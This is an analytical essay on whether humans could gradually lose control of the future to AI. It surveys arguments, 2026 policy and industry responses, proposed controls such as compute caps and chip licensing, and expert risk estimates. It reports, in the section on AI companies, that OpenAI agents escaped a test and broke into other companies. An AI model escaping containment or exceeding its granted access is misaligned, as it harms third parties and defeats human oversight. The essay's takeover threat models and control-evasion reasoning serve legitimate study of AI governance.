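If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, they would be very unlikely to seize power on their own initiative. A future in which no human had any say would also be much less likely, because some owners and rulers would notice that they were losing power and have capable AI systems to help them keep it. Strategy-stealing is a good argument for both claims. But it preserves whatever distribution of power exists when AI takes over most work, so it doesn't help people who have little power to begin with. Whether billions of people or a few dozen ran the future would depend on who owned the systems and whose orders they followed.

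Nobody has yet shown that alignment will make AI systems reliably obedient. Duvenaud argues that obedience wouldn't be enough to keep people in control, but he also thinks that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment is partly complete when alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. If a reckless model broke into a real company's computers during a test today, people could stop the test and investigate. They might not be able to do either if the same fault appeared once AI systems were running the power grid, the food supply and the investigations.

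## Whether people would notice the loss and stop it

People can stop a gradual loss of control only if they notice it while some institution can still act on their behalf. If AI weakened workers, voters might use the state to protect them, and if the state stopped responding to voters, a free press might warn the public. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture would correct each other's failures in this way, and expect a failure in one to spread to the others.

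### How one failure causes another

People can use power in one area to gain it in another. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence legislators and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could lobby against limits on AI, then use the extra profits to lobby more. This cycle could develop without anyone planning it. States also want AI for military reasons, and some people who love a chatbot want others to stop disapproving.

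But the tobacco companies eventually lost much of this fight. Doctors, journalists and courts turned public opinion and the law against them, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12%. So connections between institutions can spread a correction as well as a failure, though this correction took decades.

Even if a government fully replaces the income people lose to AI, they can end up more vulnerable to that government. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and pays $15,000 of it in tax. AI takes her job, and the government taxes AI companies to pay her $35,000 a year. She can buy what she could before, but she used to bring the government $15,000 a year, and now she costs it $35,000. The government used to lose money if she stopped cooperating, whereas now it can threaten to stop paying her.

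The state has to protect people from the economy just as it loses a reason to care about them, a problem Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. A token tax would have the same effect. Voters might respond by taking more direct power, for example through frequent referendums. But this would make the state more sensitive to public opinion, which AI systems might by then be shaping. If voters then asked the state to regulate AI's influence on culture, officials would gain power over what citizens read about them.

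People can get out of this circle. Most pensioners in rich countries receive more from the state than they pay in, and they still vote. The form of redistribution also matters, because a government can let a benefit fall behind inflation without announcing it but would have to take away shares in AI companies openly. Shares would still depend on courts to enforce property rights, so they would reduce the burden on the state but not remove it.

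Nor does reinforcing feedback always run away. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose causes them to lose *g* more units elsewhere, which causes them to lose *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total loss is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

Suppose people lose one unit of control, and each unit lost leads them to lose *g* more. With *g* = 0.5 they lose two units in all, and with *g* = 0.9 they lose ten. If *g* is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left. Resistance can prevent this. If people reverse 30% of each further loss, a *g* of 1.2 falls to 0.84 and they lose about six units. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think *g* is above zero, but nobody knows whether it is above 1.

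### The resistance Jedlička expects

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment contain only reinforcing feedback, so society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. He notes that people have often fought over new technologies. The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest but expect states with AI surveillance to prevent it. He is right, though, that they pay little attention to what resistance might achieve before such surveillance is in place.

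Jedlička starts with how beliefs affect events. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. A prediction that AI will take control can also turn out false because people who believe it act to prevent it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the feared technology exists. False beliefs can motivate people to take back control just as well as true ones.

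Organised resistance is more likely to restore control, provided it ends in an enforceable agreement. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Parliament responded by making this punishable by death. Hollywood's writers did much better in 2023, when they went on strike for almost five months and the studios agreed not to make them use AI. The studios still needed writers, which may not be true in future disputes. Jedlička also imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and people it has displaced. Such a conflict could end in compromise or repression.

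He expects countries to differ too, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. These differences could preserve control in some places, and people elsewhere could copy whatever worked. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries may fall behind if they give up some of AI's benefits to protect human influence. Countries where people have less say could then become the most powerful.

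Early decisions can also last. In 1846 Britain's Parliament settled a fight between railway companies by choosing a standard track width, which most of the world's railways now use. A rule that people must always be able to overrule an AI system might last in the same way, but so might a decision not to have such a rule.

Finally, people may become attached to AI systems. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak. People with such bonds might oppose restrictions on AI, which would make control harder to restore. Others might rebel against a system that kept telling them how to live, a reaction psychologists call reactance. They would want control back, but destroying individual robots wouldn't give them any say over how later ones behave.

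Jedlička accepts that nobody can predict how these conflicts would end. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and the gradual scenario might continue for years before unrest interrupted it. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a loss of control would be smooth, but much less reason to expect people to keep control.

### How well institutions work now

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want, which may be too generous. In a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the wishes of rich people and organised interest groups were taken into account. Citizens may also be getting worse at following complicated arguments. The share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017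 to 28% in 2023.

The study by Gilens and Page is less damning than it sounds. Other political scientists reanalyzed the same data and found that rich and middle-class Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. When the two groups disagreed, the middle class got its way 47% of the time.

The criticism also doesn't refute the argument for gradual disempowerment, which depends only on institutions serving people to some degree. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to defend it. The criticism is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who expects society to correct itself in time.

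### What the public and the states have done

Large majorities of people say they want slower and more careful AI development, as Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*. But this doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it doesn't show that people have noticed a loss of control. Someone who fears for their job may want AI to slow down without having noticed that AI is in effect making the decisions at the benefit office.

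Local opposition to data centres has had more effect. Some councils have refused to let companies build them after residents objected. The companies can look elsewhere, and a refusal doesn't affect what kind of AI they develop. But automation doesn't remove this form of leverage, because an AI company that needs no human workers still needs land, power and planning permission.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI. In June, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described these laws as transparency legislation and called for stricter rules like those for aircraft. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or less than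 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws can help people notice a problem, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### What AI companies and their staff did

An accident slowed AI development before any law did. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

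A week later, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so, and Willison (2026) soon put the number at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. So the letter changed nothing directly, but it showed each company that many people at its rivals would welcome a joint limit, which competitors in a multipolar trap often can't tell.

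A joint limit matters because one company's refusal does little if a rival takes its place, as an earlier dispute shows. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly a thousand employees urging their own companies to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

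In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down, although he expected progress to keep seeming fast. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

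Amodei (2026) followed this up on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside audits and let evaluators work inside the company. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, on the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

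Anthropic also made two changes of its own, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a company deliberately changing its pace. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% that morning, which is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish restraint.

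The waiting period will probably matter less for now. If each model helps to build the next, a wait of *w* days allows at most

365/w

generations a year. This is 26 generations with Anthropic's 14 days but only four with a 90-day wait. No company builds 26 generations a year today, so 14 days is a weak limit unless AI speeds up research enormously. Even 90 days wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be.

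### Objections to the companies' plans

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Critics objected for very different reasons.

Some think the companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect because the government can punish banks, while the outside monitors Amodei had proposed lacked that backing. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted regulation but didn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, since they would put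 the limits into law and let the government stop a company, but Karpf's objection holds until Congress passes such a law.

David Sacks, who advises the White House, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had already objected to a bill written by Anthropic that covered every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought the bill would eventually cover most start-ups. His worry is reasonable because computing gets cheaper every year. A revenue threshold like New York's would exempt small companies, but that would include any with a dangerous model.

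Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. But in June his company, Anthropic, had called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

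Governments have made no agreement of this kind. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no binding limits. On 30 November 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for global action on AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

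Jedlička is right that people are reacting before they have lost control, and that their expectations already affect what companies do. But competition has kept the reaction weak, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted. The binding laws mostly require disclosure. The slowdowns have been short, and the companies could end them whenever they liked.

### Measuring human influence

Polls that show people are worried don't show how much influence they still have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that influence separately for each part of society. Economists could track AI's share of national income as distinct from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. Other researchers could track who creates the most popular books and videos, how complicated laws have become, and how often AI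 takes part in lobbying.

A slow decline would be hard to spot even with good data. Suppose an index of human influence falls by one point a year but also varies randomly by about three points. It would take about eight yearly readings for the trend to reach twice its standard error. With equally noisy quarterly readings, it would take about five years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that small losses of human control in armies may go unnoticed until commanders have already given up their authority.

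The index could also measure the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the people in those teams adopt their assistants' judgments, a count of decisions "made by humans" would stay high while human influence fell. An average can also hide changes. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, their measure of human influence, H, doesn't show how influence is divided among people, so it could stay the same while a few owners gained what everyone else lost.

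A better approach would be to test whether people can still reverse decisions, since that ability is part of control. An auditor could pick a hundred recent decisions at random, have the responsible officials try to reverse them, and record how many they reversed and how long it took. An office that reversed 90 in a week would be under much better control than one that reversed 20 in a year, even if a person had signed every decision in both. The test would be imperfect, because the auditor would have to leave out decisions that would hurt someone if reversed, and officials might prepare for it.

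### Reserving decisions for people

Governments could also require that people, rather than AI, make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues consider such rules useful but probably temporary, because the benefits of breaking them will grow as AI improves. Suppose human review costs a bank $1 million a year more than letting AI decide, and inspectors catch half the banks that skip it. A yearly fine above $2 million is enough to make review worthwhile. If better AI raises the extra cost of review to $100 million, the fine has to exceed $200 million. If the government left the fine unchanged, banks would soon have no financial reason to comply.

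This is a good argument against reserving every decision for people, but a weaker one against reserving a few. Being slow is a much bigger competitive disadvantage in share trading than in amending a constitution. People could keep the decisions that determine how all the others are made, such as changing the constitution, appointing judges, starting a war or replacing an AI system that runs a public service. A country would lose little if most of these took months. War is the exception, since an enemy with faster weapons may not wait.

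The people who made these decisions would still need to understand them. If ministers chose judges from a list that an AI system had drawn up for reasons they couldn't follow, the rule would ensure that ministers signed the appointments but would give them little control over who was appointed.

### Stopping short of superhuman AI

Aguirre proposes avoiding much of this problem by not building AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. He argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high intelligence, wide generality and the ability to act independently. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car acts independently but is also narrow. People could keep developing such tools, including very powerful ones, as long as none combined all three traits.

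He compares controlling a superhuman system to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he says a race to build such systems can end in only four ways: the competitors agree to stop or someone makes them; one wins and stops the rest; they destroy each other's ability to continue; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks only the first is safe.

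To stop the race, he proposes limiting the computation that goes into a model to 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which it can run to 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers of systems that combined all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of carelessness, and executives could be personally liable. Companies would also need licences, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. For the most capable, they would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before they built it.

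The limits on computation are easier to enforce than most limits on software, because only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. The chips could be designed to work only with a regularly renewed licence, and could help prove where they are. If a chip responds to a signal within ten milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because nothing travels faster than light.

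Aguirre admits that such limits would get harder to maintain. He cites evidence that image-recognition programs needed 2.5 times less computation each year to perform equally well. If this were true of the most capable AI too, a developer could match today's 10²⁷ operations in five years with

10²⁷/2.5⁵ ≈ 10²⁵.

To keep working, the limit would have to fall to about the level that Sacks already considers unfair to start-ups. Aguirre presents the limits as a way to buy time, and they could do that.

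The plan would also leave much of the gradual problem unsolved. A company could replace most of its staff with separate tools, none of them superhuman at everything, and a government could watch its citizens with narrow software. People would keep more bargaining power than in a world of superhuman general AI, because someone would still have to combine the tools and decide how to use them, though the state might need far fewer people than it does today.

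### A body strong enough to steer

Most of these remedies depend on international agreement, because a country that adopts them alone may lose ground. Governments have managed this before, most successfully with the gases that damaged the ozone layer, but it depends on catching cheats quickly. In the earlier example of the two banks, each firm kept its promise if it valued next year's earnings at 57% or more of this year's. That assumed its rival noticed cheating within a year. If detection takes *k* years, cooperation requires

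dᵏ ≥ 4/7.

*d* has to be at least 76% when *k* = 2, and at least 89% when *k* = 5. Counting chips could keep *k* small. But even quick detection might not be enough, because a country that secretly gained a year's lead in AI might keep it permanently.

AI could make agreement easier as well as more necessary. Early farmers couldn't foresee where farming would lead, negotiate with millions of others, or enforce a deal. AI systems might forecast the effects of a policy, find compromises between thousands of groups, and check whether everyone kept to the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in tools for forecasting and collective bargaining for this reason. If such tools worked, humanity could choose its long-run direction deliberately for the first time, instead of living with whatever competition produced. But people would have to build and trust the tools while they still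 had the power to choose.

A body that could enforce such a choice would also be dangerous. Under Aguirre's plan, whoever renewed the chips' licences could switch off most of the world's advanced AI, which by then might be running hospitals and power grids. He suggests requiring signatures from several independent authorities. Suppose there are five, and each has a 10% chance of being captured by someone who wants to abuse the system. The table gives the chance that enough are captured to permit a forbidden system, or to shut down every permitted one.

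| Signatures needed | Could permit a forbidden system | Could shut everything down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures protects fairly well against both kinds of abuse, but only if the authorities are really independent. If all five relied on the same AI system for advice, one flaw in it could mislead them all. And if the United States and China together controlled three of the five, they could do whatever they agreed on.

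The members could also limit the body's power by making its authority expire every five years unless they renewed it. Each generation could then change its mind, but every government would also have a reason to prepare secretly for the agreement's end, and those preparations could restart the race.

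## How likely the loss of control is

People who estimate the risk from AI have published figures ranging from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Much of this spread arises because they are answering different questions, but they also disagree about whether governments will ever agree to slow AI development. Very few of them have estimated how likely people are to lose control of the long-run future.

### What AI researchers thought in 2023

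The most widely quoted figure, 5%, comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

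The question had no deadline and combined two outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks extinction is nearly impossible but expects people to end up rich and powerless. She could reasonably answer 2% or 60%, depending on whether she considers comfortable powerlessness "severe".

A small change in wording can also affect the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard who were asked almost the same question. They had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference. But their question also included the word "unimpeded", which seems to rule out the laws and treaties that might prevent a disaster.

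Kauk asked 241 language models the original question, and their median answer was 10%. This is hardly independent evidence, because the models probably repeat what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, so someone who consults several chatbots could easily think that experts agree.

### Surveys from 2026

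Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026. AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They did so for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for one in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. These are the median answers:

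| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything this deadly happened.

These figures measure deaths, so another answer in the survey is more relevant to loss of control. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, will become authoritarian by 2040. Most citizens of the countries that did would then have lost control, though to other people rather than to AI.

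In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Most had presumably chosen this work because they already thought the risk was high. They also interpreted the question in different ways. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, while another thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not be bad.

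In a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more, though losing control of AI isn't the same as losing control of the future. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, almost all the foreign policy experts agreed that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. That is a shift of power between groups of people, which may or may not lead to people losing power altogether.

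### Who will be in control in 2035

In summer 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked hundreds of technology experts whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. According to Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), 56% said no and 44% said yes.

The respondents were internet experts and "highly engaged netizens" who chose to take part, so the 12-point gap doesn't show what experts in general thought. Elon University also describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that the systems will allow control, so the figure may include people who hoped for this but didn't expect it. The question was about people's own lives, not the direction of civilisation.

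The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman predicts that people will hand over routine decisions but never ones such as whether to go to war, because nobody could justify those by pointing to a machine. The political scientist Rob Reich expects human agency to shrink because AI developers aim to match or exceed human performance. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, thinks the most common outcome will be that people believe they are in control but choose from options drawn up by AI. If he is right, most respondents to even a good survey in 2035 could report feeling in control when they aren't.

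### High and low estimates

Duvenaud told Wiblin in 2025 that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He uses "doom" to mean that almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people might still be alive. He expects competition to replace humans with beings that care about little besides growth, because every animal so far has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die out.

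But when Wiblin asked what the figure would be if a lively future full of competing minds counted as good, Duvenaud lowered it to between 5% and 10%. The remaining risk was mainly that a stable ruler would lock in the wrong values. At least 60 percentage points of his estimate therefore depend on how good the winners' lives would be and how much that should count. In both cases, he believes humans will probably lose the competition.

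In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

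*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include a war or a plague from which people later recovered.

At the low end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as under 0.01%. He has argued that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate, and that engineers can build in safeguards. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while experts on AI risk gave 3%.

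AI Impacts' reasons for doubt include that intelligence is only one kind of power, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent even though their rulers had much better weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that a loss of control would be permanent. But colonial powers usually needed local workers and soldiers, and had more reason to leave when those people stopped cooperating.

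Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are still too unreliable to take over, but he expects slower harm as people rebuild their work around AI to make the AI more reliable. Someone can therefore give a low estimate for takeover or extinction and a high one for gradual loss of control. We can infer little about gradual loss from LeCun's figure or the superforecasters'.

### Why the figures can't be compared directly

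Some estimates assume that nobody will slow AI down, while others allow for the possibility. Let *t* be the chance that present trends continue. The overall chance of losing control is then

P(loss) = *t* × P(loss if trends continue) + (1 − *t*) × P(loss if they don't).

Suppose someone thinks the chance that humans lose control is 70% if trends continue and 10% if a treaty changes them, and considers both futures equally likely. Her overall estimate is 40%. She could truthfully give either 70% or 40% in an interview, and readers who saw both figures might think they came from two people who disagreed.

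Estimates with different deadlines are also easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he puts the risk near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. A risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. Reaching 50% would require about 21% a year, which is consistent with his remark to Patel that the risk is "significantly more" than 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

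*Existential risk from AI survey results* warns that most estimates aren't directly comparable, for reasons such as differences in the scenarios and periods they cover. For example, Carlsmith considered a single type of scenario before 2070, while Ord considered the next 100 years.

Estimates can depend heavily on the format of the answer. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they completed the phrase "1 in X". Many people evidently have no fixed belief about such a remote event.

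### A chain of premises

Forecasters can make their reasoning easier to check by breaking it into steps. For a gradual and permanent loss of control, the steps might be:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
2. People and institutions hand it most important decisions.
3. People lose their leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. Neither obedient AI systems nor laws and protests preserve their influence.
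5. People never find a realistic way to get it back.

If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

If an estimate of the chance of losing control multiplies five probabilities, the result is 33% when each is 80% and 59% when each is 90%. Few people can tell an 80% chance from a 90% chance on questions like these, yet using 90% instead of 80% nearly doubles the estimate.

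In a 2021 report, Carlsmith used a chain like this to estimate the chance of takeover. He gave six premises chances of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A chain can give too low a figure if someone estimates each step separately and forgets that the same thing may cause several of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is so competitive that each of the five steps is 98% likely. Otherwise, each is 62% likely. Every step then has an average chance of 80%, but the chance of all five is

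½ × 0.98⁵ + ½ × 0.62⁵ ≈ 50%.

People could also lose control through a coup or a sudden takeover, even if the gradual route failed, and this raises the total probability. If the three routes were independent and each had a 33% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. The real figure would probably be lower, because all three require very capable AI and so aren't independent. Similarly, AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments for existential risk often use the same evidence, so together they make a weaker case than ten independent arguments would.

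A chain can also give too high a figure. Each premise may seem likely because it fits a good story, and the story may leave out steps. If there are eight steps at 80% each, the chance falls to 17%. One step can also make the next less likely, as when visible job losses provoke resistance that protects people's votes. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that blocking an essential step lowers the risk on that route but not necessarily on others. A chain is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a number.

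### What faster timelines change

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sharply shortened its timelines. METR, which tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's help with research had sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

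They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence is about automating AI research. Building AI that is better than humans at everything may also require data from other fields, which could take much longer to collect. He also thinks Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI speeds up their work. This is a strong objection to the forecast of superintelligence but a weaker one to the forecast about AI researchers.

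Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%.

These dates have little direct effect on the total. Even if the first step were certain, the total would rise only from 33% to 41%. The question covers the coming centuries, so whether the AI arrives in 2027 or 2040 makes little difference to that step. Faster progress matters more because it leaves less time to pass laws, test AI systems and negotiate treaties. If having less time raised each of the other four steps from 80% to 85%, and the first step were still certain, the total would be 52%.

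The June survey suggests the same thing. Going by the experts' medians, someone who raised her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would put the risk of a deadly catastrophe by 2100 at 8% instead of 4%, even if she thought rapid progress was no more dangerous than before.

Faster timelines don't settle whether owners will keep control of their AI systems, whether states will keep counting votes honestly, or whether a loss would be permanent. They might even provoke the slowdown that Lifland and colleagues assume won't happen.

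### Forecasting centuries ahead

AI Impacts notes that most groups that estimate AI risk have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. It knows of no group that has shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead.

The best evidence on longer forecasts is only modestly encouraging. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Borders and the list of nuclear-armed countries both change slowly, which should have made them easier to forecast.

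Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly over much shorter periods. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates less weight, although they could have underestimated AI's abilities and still be right about its dangers.

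Errors have gone the other way too. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, and in November AI's contribution to research seemed to be five months ahead of the same scenario.

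A forecast for 2100 also covers only the beginning of the long run. If people had a 0.1% chance of permanently losing control each year, the total risk would be about 10% over a century and 39% over five centuries. The yearly risk could fall almost to zero if people built good institutions, or rise as competition weakened those institutions, and nobody has data on which is more likely.

To test longer forecasts, Duvenaud and others are training language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930, and then checking how well the models predict later headlines. If a method works on the past, forecasters could apply it to a current model and ask about 2035. The tests could also show which kinds of social change are predictable over a decade or two. But every economy in those tests depended on human work, so a method that passed them might fail if economies stopped depending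 on it.
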